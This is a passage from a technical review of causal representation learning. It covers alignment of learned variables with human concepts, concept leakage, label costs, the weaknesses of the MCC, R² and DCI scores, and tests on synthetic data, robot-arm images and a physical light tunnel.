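Marconato and colleagues prove that the no-mixing condition is equivalent to disentanglement, so alignment is stricter than disentanglement. Suppose a network records lamp angles of 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees as 3, 1, 4 and 2. This variable is disentangled because it depends only on the angle, but a user who sees it fall from 3 to 1 cannot predict how the next tilt will change it.

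Many CRL theorems rule out this kind of scrambling. A continuous, invertible function of one variable on an interval must either always rise or always fall, so if the lamp's angle is recovered elementwise and continuously, the recovered variable is monotonic in the angle. Scrambling remains possible for categorical variables, and for networks that don't achieve the recovery the theorem guarantees. A monotonic variable can also be awkward to use, for example if it barely changes between 10 and 60 degrees and then changes sharply. Marconato and colleagues allow stricter versions of the condition for applications that need them.

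The same definition applies to the person's concepts, with H in place of G. A network can therefore be aligned with the true causes but not with a particular person. Marconato and colleagues make this criticism of GlanceNets, a model some of them designed in 2022 to align learned variables with the causes of the data.

Even perfect alignment does not guarantee understanding, since a user may be inattentive or have too much information to deal with. But small mismatches often do no harm. A network that sorts apples by ripeness can represent blue differently from the user, as long as its representation of red matches the user's.

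### Concept leakage and linked concepts

Concept leakage occurs when a learned concept contains information about something outside its intended meaning. Marconato and colleagues describe an experiment with small white shapes on a black background. Researchers first used labels to train concepts for shape and size on pictures with every shape at the centre. They then moved each shape towards one of two opposite corners and trained a classifier to predict which corner, using only the learned "shape" and "size". If the classifier does better than chance, those concepts must contain information about position.

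The framework measures leakage as

Λ = (best score with the learned concepts) − (best score without them)

where the score is the average log-likelihood of the correct label Y. It also gives the bounds

I(M; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(G′; Y)

where M stands for the learned concepts, G′ for the causes that they should exclude, and I for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If M contains no information about G′, leakage is zero. Alignment implies this separation and therefore rules out leakage, but only for data on which the alignment holds. In the experiment, the encoder had never seen a shape away from the centre, so nothing in its training taught it to ignore position.

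Marconato and colleagues also claim the reverse, that zero leakage means the concepts contain no information about the excluded causes. Zero leakage on a single task doesn't show this. For example, if the task depends only on position, the leakage Λ is zero even when "shape" contains information about colour.

Labels alone do not prevent leakage, and in 2025 Fokkema and colleagues still described most remedies as heuristic. In their example, a network learns the concept "cow" from photographs taken in Switzerland and includes mountains in the concept. This correlation is compatible with alignment, because adding a cow to a scene doesn't produce a mountain. An aligned "cow" variable would respond to the cow and ignore the mountain, however often the two appeared together in training.

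Some concepts affect each other. Heating metal changes its colour, and a person who knows this would expect a variable called "temperature" to be linked to one called "colour". If the user heats real metal and the network encodes new photographs of it, both learned variables change, even if the network has no arrow between them. Marconato and colleagues show that alignment between blocks is enough for this.

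If the user instead raises the temperature variable inside the network, the learned colour doesn't change, because the network has no arrow from temperature to colour. Marconato and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a causal abstraction. Changing the temperature in the person's model and then translating the result into the network's variables must give the same answer as translating the change first and then applying it in the network.

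### Readable variables that the data do not single out

A variable can also be easy to understand without being identifiable. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021), in *Where and What?*, start with a model of simple rooms that has one latent variable for wall colour and another for floor colour. The two are independent standard normal variables, so rotated axes fit the data equally well, but each rotated variable changes both colours.

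Several of the equally good solutions may be readable. Zhu and colleagues note that digital colour can be described by its amounts of red, green and blue, or by hue, saturation and brightness. A designer might prefer hue and an engineer who calibrates screens might prefer red, green and blue, but a network cannot learn from unlabelled pictures which description to use. Marconato and colleagues make the same point about prediction, noting that a model that relies on unreadable concepts can be as accurate on training and test data as one that relies on readable concepts.

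The fact that a variable in a trained network is readable is therefore weak evidence that it corresponds to a real cause. This matters little to someone who only wants a convenient control for editing pictures, but much more to a biologist choosing which process to target with a drug.

### What it costs to match human concepts

One response is to choose data that varies in the concepts people care about. The view of "ground-truth" variables in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* supports this approach, and also lets researchers define concepts by the interactions available to them. In the position example, photographs taken before and after purely sideways moves would rule out u = x + y and v = x − y, because both change when x changes. Purely vertical moves would also rule them out, because both change when y changes.

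Researchers then need to know the concepts in advance and be able to change each one separately. This is possible for a lamp, where an experimenter can arrange one perfect intervention per variable, but no analyst can raise consumer confidence while holding the news fixed. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) requires less because it recovers only chosen concepts, up to linear transformations, instead of every latent variable. According to Moran and Aragam, the method relies on environments tied to those concepts, so someone still has to choose the concepts and collect the data.

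Labels are another option, and CRL can reduce the number needed. Marconato and colleagues consider ℓ yes-or-no concepts and a network whose variables mix them. Finding the right translation may take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples, or 1,024 for ten concepts. If each variable already matches one concept, the number grows only in proportion to ℓ, because changing each concept once reveals its variable.

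Fokkema and colleagues tested this saving on rendered images of objects with varying position, rotation, colour and lighting. They took the variables learned by CITRIS-VAE, a CRL method for sequences of images, shuffled them, and used labelled images to match them to the true ones. With their linear method, the results were:

| Labelled images | Share of variables matched wrongly | R² after matching |
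|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.43 |

A thousand labels were enough to name every variable correctly, but a linear formula still predicted the values rather poorly. A neural network did better but needed about a hundred times as much computation. Its R², which measures how well the matched variable predicts the true value, was 0.59, where 1 is a perfect score.

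The labels came from the simulator, so the experiment assumed that human concepts match the true variables without testing this. Each labelled image came with the value of every variable. Besides these labels, the method behind CITRIS-VAE requires information about which variables were changed at each time step, as Moran and Aragam note. The theoretical guarantee for linear matching requires correlations between different learned variables to be below about 0.07, although the matching method also worked in simulations with much stronger correlations.

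Real labels have to come from people, and specialised tasks need people with the relevant knowledge. Marconato and colleagues consider crowd workers unsuitable for labelling in medical diagnosis, and warn that labels from online sources or language models may omit a concept or combine several meanings. They suggest training the network on general labels first, then adjusting it with a few labels from the intended user.

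Prior knowledge can replace some of the labels. Zhu and colleagues assume that interpretable variables tend to change one area of an image in a visually simple way. In the room example, they moved along each axis and added up the visible differences between successive images. The total reached a local minimum whenever the axes lined up with wall colour and floor colour. They used this measure to rank 1,800 trained networks without labels. Its rank correlations with four label-based measures ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, and rose to between 0.45 and 0.72 when they kept only networks with more than four active variables. Without that filter, a network could score well by leaving out most of what varies in the images.

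Such visual preferences give no basis for choosing between two readable descriptions of colour. In their 2026 review, Moran and Aragam turn to labels and other annotations to make concepts meaningful. Scientists with more specific knowledge can build it into the network, for example by including known gene pathways in an encoder, but any errors and gaps in that knowledge then carry over.

All these methods favour concepts that people already have. Parisini and colleagues try to detect when one is missing. They compare a network restricted to known concepts with unnamed directions in the internal activity of another model, and look for contradictions. For the flatworlder, one polar distance should grow as the other shrinks, but an unnamed direction shortens both. They simulated a flat world and a round world 50 times each. Their score for contradictions was higher in the round world (p = 0.005)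 when they weighted directions by their effect on the prediction task, but showed no clear difference without the weighting (p = 0.12). The score can indicate that the flatworlder lacks a concept, but a person still has to work out that the concept is depth.

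## Tests on synthetic data and the scores they rely on

An identifiability theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right variables, so researchers check with experiments. Most begin with synthetic data, because they need the true values for comparison. The usual test has four steps:

1. Choose a causal model and draw values of the latent variables from it, for instance thousands of pairs of lamp angle and brightness.
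2. Turn each set of values into an observation with a mixing function, such as an image renderer or a neural network with random weights.
3. Train the method on the observations and on whatever else its theorem requires, such as environment labels or before-and-after pairs, but not on the true values.
4. Encode new observations and compare the learned variables with the true ones.

A simulator can generate data that meets a theorem's assumptions exactly. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses one data set to test exact recovery and another, built to meet a different theorem's assumptions, to test approximate recovery. Testing on such data is a sensible way to check a theorem, because any failure must come from the training procedure or from too little data. But success doesn't show how well the method works when its assumptions are wrong.

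Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVerse*, describe a trade-off between realism and precise evaluation. Simple simulations allow exact scoring but look nothing like real scenes. Real data sets rarely include a record of the true causes, so a method that does well on them may only have picked up useful correlations. Their benchmark contains detailed simulations of people, robots, traffic and physical processes, with 3 to 129 latent variables per scene, whereas the earlier benchmarks they list have at most ten. They found that existing CRL methods were still hard to apply to complex images. A light tunnel, a physical apparatus with computer-controlled settings, instead provides real measurements with known causes.

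### Three ways to score recovery

The most common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For d true variables Z and learned variables Ẑ,

MCC = max_π (1/d) · Σ_i |corr(Z_i, Ẑ_π(i))|

where π pairs each true variable with a different learned one. The formula ignores the sign of each correlation, since a learned angle that runs backwards is just as good. With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, MCC tolerates a change of units. Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, also tolerates any monotonic stretching.

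R² measures how well all the learned variables together predict each true variable. Researchers fit a linear formula or a small network and compute

R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the true variable)

and then average over the true variables. As *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) notes, linear mixing affects MCC but not R², which is why that paper reports both.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and papers usually emphasise the first part. Researchers train a predictor for each true variable, often a set of decision trees, and record how much it relies on each learned variable. Let p_i be the way in which learned variable i's importance divides among the true variables. Its disentanglement score is

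D_i = 1 − H(p_i) / log d

where H is entropy, a measure of spread. If all the importance belongs to one true variable, D_i is 1. With two true variables, a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.53 and an even split gives 0. The overall score is an average in which more important learned variables count for more.

Suppose a network returns the sum and the difference of the lamp's angle and brightness, and that these two are independent and have equal variance:

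| Score | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MCC | 0.71 | Each learned variable has a correlation of 1/√2 with each true one |
| R² | 1 | A linear formula can recover both true variables |
| DCI disentanglement | 0 | Each learned variable matters equally for angle and brightness |

All three values are correct. R² suits theorems that guarantee affine recovery, and researchers also use it for blocks of variables. MCC and DCI test whether the network has separated the individual variables. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 62 papers on CRL and nonlinear ICA from 2020 to 2025 in *Who Guards the Guardians?* and found that 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI.

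### A robot arm and three lights

An early success on images came from Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*. They simulated a robot arm above three touch-sensitive lights and called the data set CausalCircuit. The four latent variables are the position of the arm and the brightness of the red, green and blue lights. The arm can brighten any light by pressing its button, and the green and blue lights also brighten the red one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average brightness of the green and red lights is

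green: 0.2 + 0.6 · b_G

red: 0.2 + 0.6 · min(1, z_G + z_B + b_R)

where b_G and b_R are 0 for an untouched button and 1 for one pressed at its centre, and z_G and z_B are the current brightness of the green and blue lights. Each light also varies at random around its average.

The method trains on pairs of images from before and after a random intervention on at most one variable. The noise affecting the other variables stays the same, and the interventions are unlabeled. Brehmer and colleagues prove that such pairs identify the causal graph and every variable, up to the order of the variables and an invertible rescaling of each. The theorem requires that the interventions be hard, that every variable sometimes be the target, and that each variable be a real number.

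In the network they designed for such pairs, an encoder turns each image into noise terms, and a second part computes the causal variables from those terms. If the arm moves onto the green button, the green and red lights may both change, but the lights' noise terms do not. The network can therefore identify the target of an intervention from which noise term changed. It also learns how each causal variable depends on the noise terms, and the researchers can extract the graph from these dependencies.

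The images had 512 × 512 pixels, but a separate network first compressed each one to 16 numbers. The table gives the median of three training runs. Graph errors are the number of arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to correct the graph.

| Method | DCI disentanglement | Interventions identified | Graph errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | 0.97 | 100% | 0 |
| Same design without causal links | 0.34 | 100% | 5 |
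| Ordinary autoencoder (β-VAE) | 0.39 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Slot attention, which divides images into objects | 0.38 | not applicable | not applicable |

The model without causal links kept the information about the true variables, since its own variables predicted them with an error that rounds to zero. Its score was low because it mixed the true variables together. As with the dimmer lamp, the model probably described the data by their noise terms and had no separate variable for the brightness of the red light.

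A second experiment supports this explanation. Brehmer and colleagues rendered six sets of images of objects under a coloured spotlight, each with a different causal graph and 100,000 training samples. The three latent variables were the object's colour and the spotlight's colour and position. The model without causal links scored 1.00 when the graph had no arrows, but only 0.60 when all three variables were linked. The causal model scored at least 0.99 on every graph.

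The theorem fails for variables with no natural start or end, such as colours on a colour wheel or positions on a circle. If z₁ and z₂ are both points on a circle, a model can sometimes replace z₂ by z₂ − z₁ and still match all the pairs. The researchers avoided this problem in these data by using only part of each circle.

The method also had difficulty when the lights could only be on or off. In a simpler test with linear causes and a rotation as the mixing function, it worked reliably up to about ten variables. An alternative version that stored the causal graph explicitly was much less stable. Its median run found the correct graph in only four of six cases, and on almost every data set one random start succeeded and another failed. The failed runs also had a worse training loss, so they failed because training got stuck, not because of a fault in the theorem.

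### A comparison built around environment labels

Before-and-after pairs with identical noise are hard to collect outside a simulator, and more recent methods often rely on other information. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* proposes iCReN, which uses time series in which the noise changes with an observed label. In the main test, five latent variables influence one another within a time step and from one step to the next, and a three-layer network mixes them into five observed values. The data cover 256 environments with 256 time steps each (65,536 samples), and only the mean and variance of the noise differ between environments.

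The table gives the average MCC over ten runs for the better of iCReN's two versions and six rivals:

| Method | MCC | Received environment labels |
|---|---|---|
| iCReN | 0.95 | Yes |
| G-CaRL | 0.76 | No |
| β-VAE | 0.48 | No |
| IDOL | 0.47 | No |
| CtrlNS | 0.43 | No |
| LEAP | 0.37 | Yes |
| iVAE | 0.23 | Yes |

The data favour iCReN. Its theorem assumes noise whose distribution belongs to a certain family and varies with the label, and the simulator produces Gaussian noise of this kind. iCReN also uses each noise term and its square, the two quantities that matter for a Gaussian. Four of the rival methods received no labels because they are designed to work without them. LEAP received labels, but it assumes that variables do not influence each other within a time step, and here they do. The comparison fairly tests whether iCReN can use the information its theorem requires, but it provides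 little evidence about which method would do best on data that suit none of them.

In an additional test with a one-layer mixing function, IDOL's MCC improved from 0.47 to 0.70 and LEAP's from 0.37 to 0.54, so part of their deficit came from the difficulty of the mixing. iCReN still led with 0.96. In another test, with 16 latent variables instead of five and the same number of samples, iCReN's MCC fell to 0.79.

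When the latent variables influenced each other linearly, which violates one of iCReN's assumptions, its MCC was still 0.91, but its F1 score for causal arrows within a time step dropped from 0.95 to 0.28. F1 is 1 if a method finds every arrow and adds no false ones. A method can therefore recover the variables fairly well but get most of the arrows between them wrong. Even the good graph scores benefited from the evaluation using the true number of causes of each variable to decide how many arrows to keep. A scientist with real data would not know this number.

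### Testing the scores themselves

A low score in these experiments could come from a bad network or from a flawed scoring method. Joshi and colleagues separated the two by not training a network. They drew true variables at random and computed the encoder's outputs, or codes, from them with a known formula. Some of these encoders only rescale each variable. Others mix variables, drop some of them, store one variable in several codes, or return random numbers.

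Most of the tests used five true variables and 1,000 samples, with five repeats. Other runs used between 50 and 10,000 samples and up to 200 codes. For R² and DCI, the predictors trained on 80 percent of the samples and the scores came from the rest. All three scores are reliable if the true variables are independent, there are as many codes as variables, and the sample is large enough. The researchers then tested four properties that a good score should have:

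| Desired property | MCC | R² | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between true variables does not affect it | Fails | Passes | Partly passes |
| It falls only if the codes lose independent information | Fails | Partly passes | Partly passes |
| Surplus codes do not affect it | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| It is close to zero for random codes | Fails | Passes | Partly passes |

The failure with correlated variables matters most for CRL, because variables that cause one another are usually correlated. A simplified version of an example from the paper has two true variables with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and an encoder that returns

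c₁ = z₁ + 0.5·z₂

c₂ = 0.5·z₁ + z₂

The covariance of z₁ and c₁ is 1 + 0.5ρ, and the variance of c₁ is 1 + 0.25 + ρ. By symmetry z₂ and c₂ have the same correlation, and this pairing is the best one, so

MCC = (1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ)

| Correlation ρ | MCC |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |

The encoder is the same in every row, so raising z₂ by 1 while z₁ stays fixed always raises c₁ by 0.5. But when z₁ and z₂ nearly always rise and fall together, c₁ resembles z₁ whatever the mixture. The score can also fall, as it does here for moderate negative correlations, before rising towards 1 again as ρ approaches −1.

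iCReN's MCC of 0.95 therefore doesn't rule out some mixing, since its latent variables influence one another. This can't explain its lead, though, because the rivals faced the same latent variables.

R² avoids the problem only because it is 1 for any invertible linear mixture. DCI, by contrast, drops to nearly zero even for moderate mixing. The DCI score of 0.97 for the robot arm is therefore fairly strong evidence of separation, but the gap between 0.97 and 0.34 may exaggerate how badly the other methods did.

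### Random and surplus codes

MCC also rewards chance. Between two unrelated lists of n numbers, the correlation is typically about 1/√n in size. MCC selects the best match from m codes, and the largest of m chance correlations is on average about

√(2 · ln m / n)

With ten codes and 100 samples, this gives √(2 · 2.30 / 100) = 0.21 for codes that contain no information. Joshi and colleagues measured even higher scores:

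| Codes per sample | Estimate from the formula | Observed MCC of random codes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | about 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | about 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | about 0.95 |

They attribute the difference to the formula's poor accuracy for small numbers of codes and samples. They advise distrusting MCC when there is more than one code for every ten samples. This is a rough rule, because the formula does not depend on the ratio alone. At that ratio, with 1,000 codes and 10,000 samples, it gives only 0.04. They also recommend a more direct check, which is to score random codes with the same numbers of codes and samples.

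For iCReN, with five codes and about 65,000 test samples, the formula gives 0.01, so chance had almost no effect on its score. Chance matters more when researchers analyse a large network after training, because they may have thousands of internal values and only a few hundred labelled examples. R² is less vulnerable because its predictor is tested on new samples, where chance correlations do not help.

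Surplus codes cause different errors. If an encoder stores the lamp's angle as a sine and a cosine, the two together determine the angle exactly, but MCC may use only one of them. In the experiments, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two codes per variable to about 0.65 with ten, although the codes lost no information about the variables.

DCI scores can also be too high. For a linear mixture of all the variables, the score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per variable to about 0.80 with ten. *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2023), which also used the robot-arm images, took a high DCI score to indicate a one-to-one match between learned and true variables, but that inference is unreliable when there are more codes than variables.

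In one of the paper's tests, R² collapsed when the extra codes were nonlinear combinations of several variables. This contradicts the paper's opening summary, which describes R² as robust to extra codes.

### Redundant variables in a circuit

Scores also depend on which true variables the researchers decide to list. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a resistor that warms up and cools down. Sensors record the state of the circuit, which one can describe by the temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. Two physical laws connect them:

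R = R₀ · (1 + α · (T − T₀))

V = I · R

Here R₀ is the resistance at the reference temperature T₀, and α measures how strongly the material's resistance responds to heat. Suppose R₀ is 100 ohms at 20 degrees and α is 0.004 per degree. At 45 degrees the resistance is 110 ohms, so a current of 0.1 amperes requires 11 volts. Anyone who knows the temperature and the current can work out the resistance and the voltage, so only two of the four variables in the list can vary freely.

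An encoder that returns only T and I has therefore kept all the information, while one that returns only T has lost the current. A good score would be 1 for the first encoder and lower for the second. MCC, as the researchers compute it, is 1 for both, because it averages only over the variables that have a match. In a test with ten independent variables, it stayed at 1 even when the encoder kept only one of them.

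R² does better. When the variables are independent, it falls in proportion to the number the encoder drops. It also doesn't fall when the encoder drops a redundant variable that depends on just one other, as resistance depends on temperature. It is not reliable when the redundant variable depends on two others together, as voltage depends on current and resistance. In the experiments, dropping such a variable lowered R² even though the encoder had lost no information.

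The paper gives conflicting accounts of DCI. It proves that the disentanglement score approaches 1 in large samples even if the encoder drops independent variables, because a variable that no code can predict receives no weight. But it also describes an experiment in which the score fell steadily as variables were dropped. DCI can also penalise a perfect encoder. If the encoder returns both T and R, and each can predict the other, a flexible predictor may rely partly on each code, which makes the two codes look mixed.

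No score can determine whether T and I describe the circuit better than all four quantities do. An engineer who needs the voltage may prefer a network that outputs it directly, even though the voltage is redundant. A high score on synthetic data shows that a network recovered the variables the simulator's designers listed, but only under the conditions of that test and only as far as the score can measure errors. By itself, a high score is not evidence that people understand the network better than one with a lower score.

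## Tests on physical systems with known causes

Real experiments have noise, reflections and imperfect sensors, which most simulators leave out. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested three methods under these conditions using a light tunnel, and none fully recovered the causes. A later project tried only to recover groups of causes, rather than each cause separately, and partly succeeded, but it used a simulated robot.

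### The light tunnel and its simulated twin

The tunnel is a long chamber with a light source at one end. Light passes through two polarisers (filters that transmit only light vibrating in one direction) and reaches a camera. The experimenter controls five settings, which are the latent variables: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, each from 0 to 255, and the angles of the two polarisers. The tunnel also has sensors for light intensity, electric current and the polarisers' positions.

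The physics is simple. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the brightness of the lights, until the camera is overexposed. The polarisers scale the light by approximately

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles. Angles of 10 and 40 degrees therefore let through 75 percent of the light, but so do angles of 50 and 80 degrees. According to Gamella and colleagues, different settings always give different images. The evidence that separates these two cases must then lie in finer details, probably including reflections from the polarisers' frames.

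The light source flickers 2,000 times a second and the camera adds noise, so the same settings don't give exactly the same image twice. To find out how much this matters, the researchers built a noise-free simulator. They trained a small neural network on 108,900 other images from the tunnel to generate the image for any values of the five settings, and calculated the sensor readings with physics formulas. They then ran every CRL method on both real and simulated data.

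The causal graph was artificial in both cases. Turning up the red light in the tunnel does not change the green one. Instead, a computer program generated the tunnel's settings from causal rules that the researchers had written. The experiment therefore tests assumptions about the mixing function, but not assumptions about causal relations in nature, such as linearity.

### How the three methods performed

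Contrastive CRL, which Buchholz and colleagues introduced with their 2023 theorem, uses images from an undisturbed environment and from interventions on each latent variable in turn. An encoder turns each image into five numbers, and the network learns to distinguish undisturbed images from those taken after each intervention. For linear Gaussian latent variables, the log of the ratio between the undisturbed and intervened densities is a quadratic function of the variables. The method therefore restricts the network to a quadratic function of the encoder's outputs, and the function's coefficients also give an estimate of the causal graph.

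Gamella and colleagues gave it 60,000 images, 10,000 from each of six environments. The settings followed a linear Gaussian causal model, and each intervention shifted the average of one control. CITRIS, whose variables Fokkema and colleagues had matched to labelled images, instead learns from a sequence and requires labels showing which variable changed at each step. Gamella and colleagues recorded 100,000 steps for it. The green light moved towards the previous value of the red light, and the blue light towards the previous value of the green, while random changes and interventions also affected them. CITRIS assigns groups of learned numbers to the five controls, so each group should predict only its own control.

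| Method and score | Real data | Simulated data | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL, MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 | 1 |
| Contrastive CRL, graph errors | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| CITRIS, average R² for the right control | 0.092 | 0.120 | 1 |
| CITRIS, highest R² for a wrong control | 0.620 | 0.636 | 0 |

These are averages over five training runs. A reversed arrow counts as two graph errors. On simulated data, contrastive CRL made two errors in every run, either one missing arrow and one false one, or one reversed arrow. On real images, its graphs varied widely from run to run. As with iCReN, knowledge of the true number of arrows improved both graph scores.

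CITRIS failed on both real and simulated data. Its groups of numbers contained some information about the controls, but mostly not about the ones they were supposed to represent. The researchers skipped the step of the original procedure that uses the true values to select the best network, because a user would not have those values. They report that intermediate scores showed no evidence that skipping this step led to a worse network.

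Multiview CRL (2024) compares different measurements, or views, of the same event. Each view has its own encoder, and training makes the encoders agree on whatever the views have in common. The theory guarantees block recovery of the shared latent variables. In the tunnel, the image depends on all five controls. A second view, consisting of the electric current and four light readings, depends only on the three colours, and each of the two angle sensors depends on one polariser. The researchers also specified which outputs should hold the shared information.

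The method recovered the colours fairly well from the image and the second view. With one typical choice of training settings, R² was 0.81 for red, 0.71 for green and 0.88 for blue. When the image was paired with an angle sensor, R² was only 0.38 for either polariser's angle, and other settings gave values between about 0.1 and 0.5. The image encoder had not learned to find the angle, although the sensor encoders had learned to pass it on.

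This is the reverse of what the theorem would suggest. The angle sensors meet its requirement that different settings give different readings, whereas different colour settings can produce similar currents and light readings. Gamella and colleagues suspect that colours are easier because an image stores red, green and blue separately, while the angles affect the image in a more complicated way. They describe this as a guess made after seeing the results.

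### Wrong assumptions or failed training

To check that the images contained enough information, Gamella and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 labelled images to predict the five controls. It reached an R² of 0.976 on the data for contrastive and multiview CRL, and 0.914 on the data for CITRIS. They also trained multiview CRL's own image encoder with labels, and it recovered the polarisers' angles with an R² of 0.993. The failure on the angles therefore wasn't due to missing information or to an encoder that was too small.

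*Causality meets reality*, an article from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a similar gap on the CausalVerse simulations. A network trained with labels recovered the latent variables almost perfectly. Without labels, every CRL method that Chen and colleagues tested on three of CausalVerse's physical scenes had an average MCC below 0.6.

A method with a correct identifiability theorem can fail because the data violate the theorem's assumptions or because training does not find the right variables. The simulated twin helps distinguish these two causes because it removes the noise and leaves the latent variables unchanged.

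The comparison suggests that contrastive CRL performed poorly because its assumptions didn't hold. The method was designed for a mixing function without noise, and it worked reasonably well on the noise-free simulated images. Gamella and colleagues suggest that noise makes the interventions harder to detect. Retuning didn't help, and the recovery score stayed between 0.18 and 0.36 across 54 combinations of training settings. However, the simulator also smooths out fine details, including some of the reflections from the polarisers' frames, so noise may not explain the whole difference. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would have tested this explanation more directly.

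CITRIS and multiview CRL did about equally badly on both kinds of data, so noise cannot be the main problem. Gamella and colleagues checked that the training losses behaved normally, repeated the original synthetic experiments, searched over training settings and consulted the methods' developers. They still could not rule out an unsuitable network design or too little data. They concluded that the methods probably failed because of both wrong assumptions and failed training, but the tests do not identify what a developer should fix.

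The researchers also tested only three methods, and they favoured those with available code. In their view, a method that fails in such a simple and controlled system will probably fail in harder ones, but success in the tunnel would not show that it works on cells or street scenes.

### Corrections, a reply and later uses of the tunnel

After discussions with Locatello and colleagues, the researchers corrected their paper. They clarified whether different settings always produce different data, and fixed a wrong statement about the R² score for multiview CRL. In the colour experiment, R² for the second polariser's angle was about 0.64, although the method should have discarded this angle. But the controls were correlated, so even a network that kept only the colours could have predicted the angle to some extent. In the corrected paper, the researchers therefore evaluate the method only on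 the variables it should recover.

A way to detect unwanted information despite such correlations comes from Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, a paper that cites the tunnel study and shares two authors with the multiview method. Their score, T-MEX, rests on statistical tests of whether a learned variable still depends on each true variable once all the other true variables are taken into account. It counts how often the answers differ from what the theory predicts. In one simulation a learned variable was supposed to match Z₁ and exclude Z₂ and Z₃:

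| Learned variable | R² for Z₁ | R² for Z₂ | R² for Z₃ | T-MEX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Deliberately mixed with Z₂ and Z₃ | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 2.00 |

The deliberately mixed variable has the lower R² for the two variables it should exclude, so R² alone would make it look like the cleaner one. T-MEX detects both unwanted variables. The same test could show whether the tunnel's colour block contains information about the polarisers, but it would not change the main result, because the image encoder did not recover the angles.

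No later study appears to have recovered all five controls from the tunnel's images without labels. Researchers have used the tunnel for other problems. *CIDER-FM* (2026) reuses the data from the CRL test to predict a light sensor's reading after a change to the red light, with the polarisers' angles hidden. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) uses the tunnel to test classifiers in an environment that was absent from training. Neither tries to recover latent variables. Li and colleagues chose CausalVerse for their 2026 tests because it supplies the true latent values, which the tunnel also does. Because the tunnel has had limited use in testing the recovery of latent variables, it is largely unclear how much progress has been made since 2025.

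### A theorem for blocks of variables

In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) aim to recover the active block, which contains every latent variable that at least one intervention changes. This is a weaker goal than recovering every cause separately. They allow an intervention to be soft and have several unknown targets, as in the 2025 theorem by Ng and colleagues.

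The theorem looks at how an intervention changes the slope of the log density. For intervention k,

d_k(z) = ∇ log q_k(z) − ∇ log p(z)

where p is the density of the latent variables before the intervention and q_k the density after it. The symbol ∇ stands for the list of slopes, one for each latent variable. An intervention leaves the rules of all other variables as they were, so their terms cancel. This makes d_k zero for every variable that is neither a target of the intervention nor a direct cause of a target.

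As an example, take the dimmer lamp with B := −0.5·A + noise, where both noise variances are 1, and let the camera's height C vary independently. One intervention cuts the variance of the angle to 1/4. Another fits a weaker dimmer, so that B := −0.2·A + noise. The slopes for angle, brightness and camera height then change by

d₁ = (−3a, 0, 0)

d₂ = (0.21a + 0.3b, 0.3a, 0)

The active block consists of angle and brightness, and the last entry is always zero because neither intervention involves the camera.

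The theorem requires the block to contain the direct causes of all its members. The lamp satisfies this condition because the only cause of brightness, the angle, is in the block. If the experimenter had changed only the dimmer, the block would have contained only brightness. Since d₂ also has an entry for the angle, the intervention would then have had effects outside the block.

The other condition is that, at almost every value of the latent variables, the lists d_k point in as many independent directions as there are variables in the block. Here d₁ and d₂ point in different directions unless a is zero, so two interventions are enough for two variables. Two interventions that both changed only the variance of the angle would not be enough, because their lists would be multiples of each other.

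Suppose an encoder and decoder reproduce the data perfectly, and the changes in slope are confined to as many learned variables as the block has members. At any given point, switching from true to learned variables multiplies every list d_k by the same matrix. Because the lists cover all directions in the block, they can be confined to the chosen learned variables only if those variables depend only on the block. The chosen variables are therefore an invertible function of the true block. For the lamp, the two learned numbers would contain all the information about angle and brightness and none about the camera, but each could mix angle with brightness.

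This theorem assumes independent samples, a known number of latent variables and a mixing function without noise, but unlike the theorem by Ng and colleagues, it does not require a particular form of noise in the causal rules. The light tunnel's real images violate the assumption of noiseless mixing, so the theorem would give no guarantee for them.

### A simulated robot arm

Acartürk and colleagues tested their approach on images of a robot arm with six moving joints, rendered from two camera angles. The first network compresses each image to 64 numbers. Classifiers then learn to tell environments apart, and the slopes of their outputs estimate d_k. Finally, a second encoder and decoder learn the latent variables, with a penalty when the estimated changes appear in the wrong place.

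In the easier of two experiments, every joint had its own pair of hard interventions and the pictures were independent of one another. These conditions satisfy an older theorem for elementwise recovery, so the experiment does not test the new one. Acartürk and colleagues compared their method with RoboPEPP, a system that learns joint angles from labelled images. Converted from their squared errors, the typical errors in degrees were:

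| Method | Joint 1 | Joint 2 | Joint 3 | Joint 4 | Joint 5 | Joint 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRL, no labels in training | 17 | 7 | 27 | 11 | 25 | 16 |
| RoboPEPP, 1% of labels | 21 | 11 | 28 | 13 | 29 | 26 |
| RoboPEPP, 5% of labels | 16 | 7 | 21 | 9 | 22 | 16 |
| RoboPEPP, all labels | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

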